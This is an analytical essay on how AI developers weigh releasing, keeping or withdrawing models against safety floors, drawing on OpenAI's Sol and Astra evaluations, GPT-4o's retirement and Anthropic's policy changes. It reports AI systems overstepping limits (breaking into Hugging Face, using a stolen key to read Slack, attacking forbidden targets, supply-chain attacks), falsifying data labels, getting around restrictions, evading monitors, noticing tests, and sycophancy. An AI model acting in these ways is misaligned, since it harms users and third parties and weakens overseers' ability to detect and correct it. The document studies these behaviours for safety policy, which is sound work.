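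The largest test used 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had Sol and Astra each write a new one, with another language model simulating the tools they called. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. According to OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and Sol received 73. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

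Astra still did some worrying things. When asked to look into duplicate notifications, it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. It also searched for credentials more often than Sol, although it had fewer flags overall.

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built another test. It gave each model very hard hacking exercises and planted a second target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI reported before the launch that Sol tried to attack the forbidden targets in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. Sol's rate is 55.4% with maximum reasoning effort in the system card, and 48% in OpenAI's launch announcement for what appears to be the same test. Such rates depend on the settings, but all three figures for Sol are far above Astra's zero.

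Astra also did better in simulated office work designed to elicit mistakes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks. With the instructions users get by default, 3.0% of Astra's runs ended in a misaligned outcome, compared with 8.0% of Sol's.

However, Astra's written reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. Monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, although monitors that saw only actions did somewhat better. Astra sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection when OpenAI told it to.

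OpenAI argued that a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as intended, is the main protection against misbehaviour and that monitoring is an additional layer. It cited results showing that Astra complied better with security and safety restrictions, "which make us confident in still deploying this model to the ...". In effect, it let a gain in alignment outweigh a loss in monitorability. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use, which offsets some of that loss.

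Some researchers would have given monitoring more weight. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'* quotes Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now". Ryan Greenblatt, who led the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by the nonprofit Redwood Research, said that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly undermined that work. So losing the ability to monitor a model's reasoning also makes accidents harder to investigate.

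Trading monitorability against alignment is also awkward because OpenAI measured part of the alignment gain by monitoring. The monitor in the Codex test judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. As a hypothetical example, if it caught 80% of Sol's severe actions but only 40% of Astra's, Sol's 73 flags would imply about 91 severe actions and Astra's 34 would imply 85, so nearly the whole improvement would disappear. The real gap in detection rates is probably smaller, because OpenAI found that highly destructive actions tend to be detectable even without the reasoning. The office test also measured outcomes. Astra's advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is less certain than the flag counts suggest.

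The Codex test also provides OpenAI with little evidence about the worst behaviour. Neither model received a severity 4 flag, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Zero flags in 54,218 tasks shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 18,000, assuming the monitor misses nothing. A developer that handles millions of tasks would want a much lower bound.

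### What outside testers found

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the testing time was so short and Astra's reasoning so often mentioned the possibility of a test (in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest).

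When misbehaviour drops to almost none, the model may have learned to behave better or become better at noticing tests. OpenAI tried to separate these explanations in the Codex simulation by excluding cases where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This filter helps, but it can't exclude awareness that the model never wrote down, and Astra writes down less than Sol did.

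The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. It used simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and the model seemed to have internet access by accident. On September 28, almost four weeks after the release began, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

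OpenAI and AISI both tested whether the models would attack targets outside their assignment, but OpenAI found Sol far worse and AISI found Astra far worse. Both results can stand because the situations differed. OpenAI planted forbidden targets inside a hacking exercise, while AISI offered a simulated internet full of other people's software. Explicit instructions also made a big difference. In results AISI supplied for the system card, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

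AISI's result has the same weakness as OpenAI's. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and if it attacked only when it correctly believed this, the test is weaker evidence of how it would treat real developers. Anyone who discounts AISI's finding for this reason should also discount Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's test, though perhaps by less. When Astra reasoned about that test, it mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also considered how the forbidden target had got there. AISI also found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research.

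A model's risk also depends on how much damage its failures can do. AISI later had the models attack a hardened simulation of a company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, with a median of 42.6 hours, while Sol failed every time. A model that strays half as often but succeeds far more often can do more harm in total, so counting Astra's and Sol's attempts isn't enough to compare their risks. The result doesn't show that Astra could break into any particular company, because the simulation had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

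The evidence that Astra is safer than Sol is fairly good for people who delegate ordinary coding or office work. The comparison gives much weaker evidence that Astra lowers the risk of a severe cyberattack. To limit that risk, OpenAI has to rely on its safeguards and access limits, which these tests mostly left out.

OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly did worse on deception than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Rai also quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Both the comparison with the predecessor and the fixed bar counted against release, so the case doesn't show which one OpenAI would follow if they conflicted.

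### Railways and automated driving

Other fields have formal safety standards that compare new systems with existing ones. The 1999 edition of EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, describes a French principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". It requires a new guided transport system, such as a metro line, to be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing system. Because the comparison covers overall risk, the supplier can accept more of one risk if it reduces others enough. For example, a new metro could have slightly more accidents at its doors if it had far fewer collisions.

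This resembles a weighted sum more than a set of floors, and it works for railways partly because engineers can express most of the risks in deaths and injuries. Wrongful refusals, flattery and lost monitorability have no such common unit. GAMAB also starts from a system that the authorities have already accepted and whose accidents they have recorded for years. But the incumbent in the example fails the developer's own floors, and Sol had been in use only briefly. If the new system must be as good as *any* equivalent one, a supplier can't choose a poor predecessor as its reference. An AI developer that followed this rule would have to compare its candidate with the safest similar model, even if a competitor made it.

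Automated driving systems are usually compared with human drivers. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wrote in 2017 that authorities may license these systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. If the balance is clearly positive, the commission held, risks that are technically unavoidable don't justify keeping the cars off the road. Like the argument for candidate B, this counts the harm that continues while a better option is withheld. The commission also set the aim of reducing harm until it is completely prevented.

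Human driving is an outside reference that stays much the same from one software release to the next, so requiring cars to be at least as safe as human drivers prevents a gradual slide below that level. But it would allow a new version to be worse than the previous one, as long as both are safer than human drivers. GAMAB instead requires each new system to match the existing ones. Progress therefore raises the minimum, but the reference is only as good as those systems.

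Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the choice of reference more directly. Its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers. This is a stricter test than beating the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or exhausted. Lawmakers can thus build an absolute standard into a comparative one by specifying how good the reference must be.

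Rates of rare harms are hard to compare, even for cars. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American figure, a fleet of automated cars has to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. The human rate is at least known, but nobody knows how often either Sol or Astra would cause a catastrophe. For the most severe harms, an AI developer often has neither of the rates it needs to compare.

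### When the predecessor is itself a failure

Some of Astra's results fit the objection from precedent, which is that a developer can lose its absolute standard by comparing each model only with a flawed predecessor. In simulated office tasks where the model was warned or denied access, Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. That is a large improvement, and most of these situations were low-stakes, but few people would have set a cap as high as 19% before seeing Sol's score.

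The objection is right about a developer that only asks whether the new model is better. Defenders can reply that the developer could also require a minimum rate of improvement. It would release each new model that fails a floor only if that model came closer to the floor than its predecessor by a set amount.

Suppose the developer releases B at 3% harmful compliance and requires each later release to halve the excess over the 2% cap. The rate falls to 2.5%, then 2.25%, then 2.125%, and never reaches the cap. If each release instead has to cut the whole rate by a fifth, the rate falls to 2.4% and then to 1.92%, so the second release after B passes. The developer would also need larger tests, with about 11,000 harmful requests per model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2.4%. The schedule should set deadlines by date as well as by number of releases, or else a developer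 could keep B in use for years by releasing nothing new.

A strict version of the requirement, in which every failed floor must improve and no other measure may get worse, would block all three candidates, including B. B's harmful compliance is 3%, the same as the incumbent's. A and C improve on that floor, but A refuses more harmless requests than the incumbent and C agrees with more false claims. The same rule would have blocked Astra because of its lower monitorability.

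A requirement on the total shortfall works better. The incumbent exceeds its caps by a total of 2 percentage points, and B by 1. Suppose each release must reduce the total by at least half a point until it reaches zero. B passes, the next model may exceed the caps by at most half a point in total, and the one after that must meet every floor. The developer can't comply just by reducing refusals further, because B already meets the refusal cap and a model gets no credit for beating it. It has to reduce harmful compliance, although the next model could still miss another cap by up to half a point.

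That would answer the objection, since the 2% cap would still apply from a set date. But every candidate may still miss a floor when the final release is due, and the developer would then face its original choice again, with B already in use. So it has to decide beforehand what it will do if it misses the deadline. If it would simply extend the schedule, the critics were right about the floor.

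## The case for keeping the current model, and its limits

If the developer blocks A, B and C and does nothing else, the incumbent stays in use by default. There is also an argument for choosing to keep it. People have used the incumbent for months, so the developer has had a chance to see how it fails, while candidate B has only been through tests, which miss some failures.

If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing it. If the current model had that fault and handled 10 million conversations a day, the behavior would occur about 100 times a day, and somebody would probably complain. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI conceded that "our evals won't catch everything" and wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems.

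People and safeguards also adapt to a model. The developer tunes its filters to the current model's usual failures. A bookkeeper who knows the model gets totals wrong will check them. A new model that adds correctly but misreads dates could do more damage until the bookkeeper learns to check the dates. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Some had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and had built their working routines around its output.

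All this is a good reason to introduce B slowly and keep the incumbent ready for a rollback, but a weaker reason to withhold B altogether. Every model is unfamiliar until people use it, so a developer that always preferred the familiar one would never replace anything. A rollback also limits the harm from an unexpected fault. If B has a 5% chance of a fault that takes a week to notice, and the developer then switches back, the expected exposure is about a third of a day, compared with months of fewer refusals and less agreement with false claims. This calculation fails for faults that take much longer to notice, such as growing emotional dependence, and for faults that do irreversible damage in the first week, such as help with a major cyberattack. The case for keeping the incumbent is strongest for these kinds of faults, especially if the candidate is much more capable.

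### What months of use do and don't reveal

Knowing about a fault doesn't stop it. The incumbent in the example will go on giving harmful answers tomorrow.

Use also doesn't guarantee that the developer learns about a fault. By April 2025, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 11 months, and OpenAI's deployment process still had no test for sycophancy. That month a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, died by suicide. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports his parents' allegation that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the chatbot kept talking with him. If that is true, months of use had produced plenty of evidence, but OpenAI hadn't acted on it to fix the model.

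A familiar model can also be erratic. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about topics such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, five times each, and had a language model score the replies from 1 to 10. On recognising a crisis, GPT-4o averaged 8.41 with a standard deviation of 2.26. GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the next generation, averaged 9.20 with a standard deviation of 1.03. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. These conversations lasted ten turns, so they provide little evidence about the months of contact described in the lawsuits, but they suggest that the newer model was more predictable in a crisis.

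The developer set the floors after releasing the current model. That explains why the model fails them, and someone might cite it as a defense, but it doesn't make 3% harmful compliance any more acceptable. If the floors apply only to new models, the developer can avoid them for as long as it delays replacing the old one.

### Why a developer that runs the incumbent is not a bystander

Many people feel that releasing a flawed model is worse than keeping a flawed model in place, because a release starts a harm, while keeping the old model only lets a harm continue. Philosophers call this the difference between doing and allowing harm. In Philippa Foot's essay *Killing and Letting Die*, from the mid-1980s, a driver hurrying to save five people may pass by one person who also needs rescue, but may not run over someone lying in the road.

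On Foot's account, though, a person does harm by starting a harmful sequence of events *or by keeping it going*. A person merely allows harm when they fail to stop a sequence that would continue without them. The incumbent's harmful answers wouldn't continue without the developer, which trained the model, produces every answer on its own computers, charges for many of them, and could switch the model off at any time. By Foot's test, the developer therefore does harm by keeping the incumbent, just as it would by releasing B, even though keeping the incumbent involves no new release.

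The developer is more like a bystander if it has published a model's weights and other people run the copies. It made that use possible but can no longer stop it. Withdrawing the current model also looks more like allowing harm than causing it, since people are harmed by losing help rather than by receiving harmful answers. Even so, a company that encouraged people to rely on its product bears some responsibility for what happens to them when it withdraws it.

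The preference for the incumbent could also be status quo bias, which is favouring an option because it is the current one. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest that people who object to both raising and lowering a quantity should explain why its present level is best. To apply a similar check to models, suppose B were already in use and someone proposed replacing it with today's incumbent, which is better on no floor and worse on two. Hardly anyone would approve. Anyone who still opposes the switch to B has to rely on transition costs or the risk of unknown faults in B. Bostrom and Ord accept both as legitimate reasons, but people can estimate them, and they shrink as B gets more testing.

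The developer needs a rule for the current model as well as for the candidates. It could hold the current model to the same floors and withdraw it if it fails, exempt it until a fixed date, or replace it with any candidate that scores at least as well on every measure that has a floor.

### Withdrawing an incumbent that fails

Holding every model to the same floors is the simplest policy. In the example, the incumbent fails two of the three floors, so the developer would withdraw it. No candidate meets all three either, so users would have no model unless the developer could restore an older version that does.

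Before the developer concludes that no model passes, it should check whether an earlier version does. Suppose the incumbent's predecessor met every floor, with 1.8% harmful compliance, 4.8% wrongful refusal and 9.5% agreement with false claims, and the developer replaced it because it was worse at mathematics. The developer could then meet the floors by giving up some capability. But the older version needs the same tests as a new one, because the developer probably released it under looser floors or none.

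In April 2025, OpenAI restored the March version of GPT-4o, which was still sycophantic, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. The rollback removed the worst of the behaviour but left a milder form in use.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o altogether when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. Most users lost access to the older model, and thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours. Paying subscribers got GPT-4o back.

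The protests show that withdrawing a model can hurt people who rely on it. In Lai's sample, about 13% of posts described depending on the model for work and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. The percentages can't be generalized to ordinary users, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which used the protest hashtag. Lai also found that much of the grievance was about losing the choice of model, which suggests that notice and a transition period could have reduced the anger.

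Mint reports that in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for the time being. The company kept offering it even though it had a newer model available.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share was low partly because users had to pay at least $20 a month and pick the model from a submenu for every new chat, and it could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. The announcement didn't mention harm, but according to people The Wall Street Journal interviewed, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because they found its potential for harm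 difficult to contain.

Ordinary subscribers had 15 days' notice before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Business and education customers could keep using it inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, about nine weeks after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Most of the people who were emotionally attached to the model had the shorter notice. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o in its API, so other companies could still build it into their own products and offer it to the public.

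Lawsuits over GPT-4o began in August 2025, when Raine's parents sued. By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). The suits allege that the model encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions, among other harms. Courts have yet to test these allegations.

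Raine died before GPT-5 came out, so his case doesn't bear on whether OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o once it had a successor, but two other cases do. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) describes a suit by the family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced the model he was attached to. He returned when OpenAI restored GPT-4o, and later killed himself. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports an October 2026 suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication and advised her to hide it from her doctors. She died on February 12, 2026, the day before OpenAI retired the model.

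OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said that the conversations involved an older model, and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026). That may reassure people who use ChatGPT now, but if the newer models were already better at this in February, it also strengthens the case that OpenAI should have withdrawn the older one sooner.

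Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt, and Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that removing it could lead to suicides. Neither the lawsuits nor these accounts show whether the model raised or lowered the risk of suicide overall. The American suicide rate is roughly 14 per 100,000 people a year, so a group of 500,000 users would include about 70 suicides a year even if the model had no effect. Only a comparison of similar people using different models could settle the question, and a developer that wants to defend keeping its current model because its risks are known should have made one.

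The episode supports withdrawing a model with notice over removing it suddenly or keeping it indefinitely. OpenAI could have announced in August that it would retire GPT-4o in, say, three months, closed it to new users immediately, and used the time to help dependent users move. Some people would still have been exposed to the model's faults for those three months. Instead, OpenAI kept the model for six more months and gave no public end date for most of that time.

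### Exempting the incumbent until a fixed date

The developer can put that idea into practice by setting a fixed date. In the example, it blocks A, B and C now and lets the incumbent run until, say, June 30. If no model meets every floor by then, the developer withdraws the incumbent anyway. The date gives users time to prepare and the training team a deadline. Until then, the developer is blocking B while running an incumbent with the same rate of harmful compliance, which it can justify only as a way of giving people time.

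The EU's AI Act contains an exemption of this kind. *Article 111* gives companies that put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply. The obligations apply to later models from the start, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An amendment to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, as the law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delayed other obligations, but the adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not change the 2027 deadline.

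*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, calls the exemption sensible because compliance takes a lot of time and effort. That is a fair reason to give companies time for documentation and risk assessments. It is a weaker reason to delay a cap on harmful answers, because the extra time doesn't help the people those answers hurt.

Two years is also long compared with the life of a model. GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT and was removed almost 18 months before the EU deadline. GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025 and removed from ChatGPT by March 11, 2026. A developer that gave its own existing models the EU's two years would in practice exempt many of them permanently. A few months would be more suitable.

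The same article's rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, can discourage improvements. Systems on the market before the new rules apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company can therefore avoid the rules by leaving an old system unimproved. A fixed deadline avoids that incentive because it applies whether or not the company changes the system.

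The Act's outright bans have no such grace period. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that they apply to a system regardless of when it came on the market. A developer could similarly exempt its current model from the cap on wrongful refusals for a few months, but never from a floor against help with biological weapons.

### Replacing it with any candidate that is no worse

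The remaining policy lets the developer replace the incumbent with any candidate that is at least as good as the incumbent on every measure that has a floor. In the example, this allows B but not A or C. Users keep a service, and no measured fault gets worse.

Noise in the test results makes this harder to apply. B and the incumbent both have a true harmful compliance rate of 3%. If the developer tests each on 1,000 requests, B will score worse than the incumbent nearly half the time by chance. The developer therefore has to allow a small margin. It should measure that margin against the same earlier model each time, rather than the latest release, so that small declines don't add up.

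A "no worse" policy applied to raw scores can also keep a bad model in place. Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. The average score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, and in the conversation about panic attacks it fell from 9.68 to 7.64. A developer following the policy would have kept GPT-4o because of that decline, along with its failures to notice that someone was in danger.

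Comparing shortfalls solves part of this problem. Suppose the developer had set a floor of 9 on both scores. GPT-4o would miss the floor on crises by 0.59, while GPT-5-mini would meet both floors, so its lower score on advice wouldn't count against it. In the invented example, the rule still allows only B.

The average can still hide a serious decline, as the panic attack scores show. A developer that relies on this rule therefore needs separate floors for the situations it worries about most, and a deadline, without which B could stay in use indefinitely.

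## The case that the floors were set wrongly

Blocking the candidates, releasing B and keeping the incumbent all take the floors as given. The developer could instead decide that it set them wrongly. The argument is that if capable people have tried for long enough and no model passes, the floors are probably wrong.

Repeated failure is evidence that the floors are out of reach, and it is stronger evidence when each attempt had a good chance of success if they were within reach. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that no method it might plausibly find could meet its floors at 20%. Suppose also that each serious attempt has a 50% chance of success if the floors are within reach. After three failures, the probability that they are out of reach rises to about 67%. If each attempt had only a 10% chance, perhaps because the team was small or busy with other work, three failures would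 raise the probability to only about 26%. Candidates A, B and C also share data and methods, so their failures are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be.

A floor can be right even if no model can meet it. Suppose a chemical plant may emit at most 1 gram of a poison a day because more would make the neighbours ill. If no engineer can build a plant that emits less than 5 grams, the neighbours will still fall ill at 5. The developer can conclude that a floor is wrong because no model can meet it only by assuming that some model can meet any well-chosen floor. That assumption is reasonable if the developer set the floor as a goal for its engineers, but not if it set the floor at the point where harm becomes unacceptable. The developer also can't claim that compliance is impossible, since it can always comply by releasing nothing.

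The developer therefore needs to say what is wrong with the floors, apart from the fact that its models fail them.

### Level, measure and scope

A floor has the wrong *level* if it is stricter than the harm justifies. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has corrected a few such mistakes in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Under the first version, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would trigger much stricter safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that this level of ability didn't call for such safeguards and had it prompt further testing instead, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

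Anthropic also used to require a round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In its log of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late, and it then extended the interval to six months. Its stated reason, that rushed tests are worse at showing what a model can do, would hold even if it had been on time, though the extension looks like moving a deadline after missing it.

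A test with the wrong *measure* counts things that aren't the harm, such as the permitted translations that lowered GPT-5.5's score on hateful content. A measure can also be too vague to apply. Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether that meant doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it meant overall progress, then revised the threshold again in July and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

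A floor's *scope* is wrong if it covers cases where the harm can't arise, or binds someone who can't prevent it. The developer in the example might apply its 2% cap on harmful compliance to a version that only its own red team uses. The red team needs harmful answers to study, so a model that met the cap would be useless to them.

### Twenty noisy tests

Even if every floor is right, a developer that runs many tests can reject good models by chance. Suppose a model meets all 20 floors, but noise in the tests gives it only a 95% chance of passing each one. If the errors are independent, it passes all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a developer has three such models, there is about a 26% chance that each fails at least one test. The developer might then conclude that no model could meet all the floors at once, even though all three did.

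A 95% chance of passing is not unusually low for a single test. If a test uses 1,000 harmful requests and caps the failure rate at 2%, a model with a true failure rate of 1.4% will exceed the cap by chance about one time in 20. If the developer also requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below the cap, the same model will pass only a little more than a third of the time.

The earlier calculation about ten or twenty floors concerned models that actually miss some of them, whereas this one concerns models that fail only because of noise. Better testing can help a model pass only in the second case.

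The errors are usually correlated, which makes it easier for one good model to pass every test. Several tests may use the same grading model, so one quirk of the grader affects them all. If the 20 tests fall into five groups of four, and the tests in each group always pass or fail together, a good model passes everything about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If all 20 pass or fail together, the figure is 95%.

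A fault in the questions, as with the translation requests, tends to make every candidate fail, so three failures can be weaker evidence than they seem. If errors affect all three models alike, the chance that none passes all 20 independent tests is 64%, compared with 26% if errors occur separately for each model.

If the noise comes from having too few questions, adding more helps. With 4,000 harmful requests instead of 1,000, the model with a true rate of 1.4% passes about 99.9% of the time. If all 20 tests were that reliable, it would pass the whole set about 98% of the time. Asking the same 1,000 questions again helps less, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not in the developer's choice of questions. Neither method corrects for a biased grader.

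The developer can do less testing by repeating only the failed tests, with new questions. If a model may pass each test on either of two tries, the good model's chance of passing all 20 rises from 36% to 95%. But second tries also help bad models: one that truly misses a floor and has a 20% chance of passing that test on one try has a 36% chance with two. The developer can avoid most of this problem by pooling the results of both rounds and applying the cap to the total.

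Before a developer rewrites any floor, it should check whether larger tests would resolve the problem. But if it tested a candidate like C on a thousand false claims and the candidate agreed with 14% of them, noise can't explain why it exceeded the 10% cap.

### How Anthropic gave up its higher floors

The best-documented argument that a developer set its own floors wrongly comes from Anthropic. Its first RSP, published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. As models became more capable, Anthropic had to protect them better against misuse and theft of their weights. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 by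 the time it reached ASL-3.

The policy warned that complying with higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs, so Anthropic knew from the start that it might set floors nobody yet knew how to meet. The policy also stated in bold type that Anthropic would pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this structure and described two thresholds well beyond the models of the time. The first was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic expected both to require ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against theft by state-level attackers, and made it a minimum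 for the second. It wrote that the safeguards were meant to reduce risk to acceptable levels and called them "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. These included classifier models that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later judged that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible at reasonable cost, and that the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards.

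Anthropic drew a different conclusion about the higher levels. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security against state-level theft now appears only among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. The general commitment to pause is gone, apart from some promises that depend on what competitors do. In its place, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that are not "hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months that must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

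Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince governments and other companies to act, but its tests couldn't show clearly when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve.

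As evidence for the last point, Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. RAND called this level "currently not possible" and wrote that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

This evidence covers only part of what Anthropic gave up. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, says the old policy's ASL-4 security standard corresponds to RAND's SL4, one level below SL5. Version 2.2 of the policy did say that a model able to accelerate AI development might need more than ASL-4 security. RAND's statement therefore supports the claim that Anthropic could have faced an impossible requirement at that threshold, but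 it doesn't show that the minimum Anthropic had written down was impossible.

### Karnofsky's argument for achievable targets

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made the fullest case that the old targets were badly chosen. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In his view, an ambitious but achievable target makes a company work harder on safety if the company can be confident that meeting it is a good use of effort.

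Karnofsky's main example of success is the work on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give answers it should refuse. Making Claude resistant to them in the areas covered by ASL-3 took far more than good research. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and with partners who offered Claude on their own platforms. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very much like the RSP. He is less sure that this goal deserved all the effort it received.

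The ASL-3 security standard worked less well. Staff interpreted it in different ways, one achievable but not very ambitious and another ambitious but not reasonably achievable. Karnofsky wrote that the targets for the two upper thresholds were not close to achievable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities at those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers in that time unless the company paused, potentially for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was much the same.

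He traced the problem to how Anthropic had chosen its targets. It had written down the safeguards that would make the risk low, without asking what a company could do in the time available. He thought this put pressure on the company's own risk assessments and wasted effort that could have reduced risk elsewhere. He thinks safety policies should reduce risk as much as possible for a given burden on the business, because a company that accepts huge burdens for modest benefits will fall behind or turn against the policy.

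Karnofsky works for the company whose decision he was defending, and nobody outside it can check what its teams would have done under a different policy. His account is still useful because both outcomes came from the same policy at the same company. A demanding target produced results when staff could see how to reach it, but caused confusion when they couldn't. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the common experience that people stop working towards a deadline they are certain to miss.

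### What the critics said

Semafor reported the change as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, and many people who followed the company closely saw it as a broken promise. They had good grounds to think Anthropic had made one, because its statement to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, had called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

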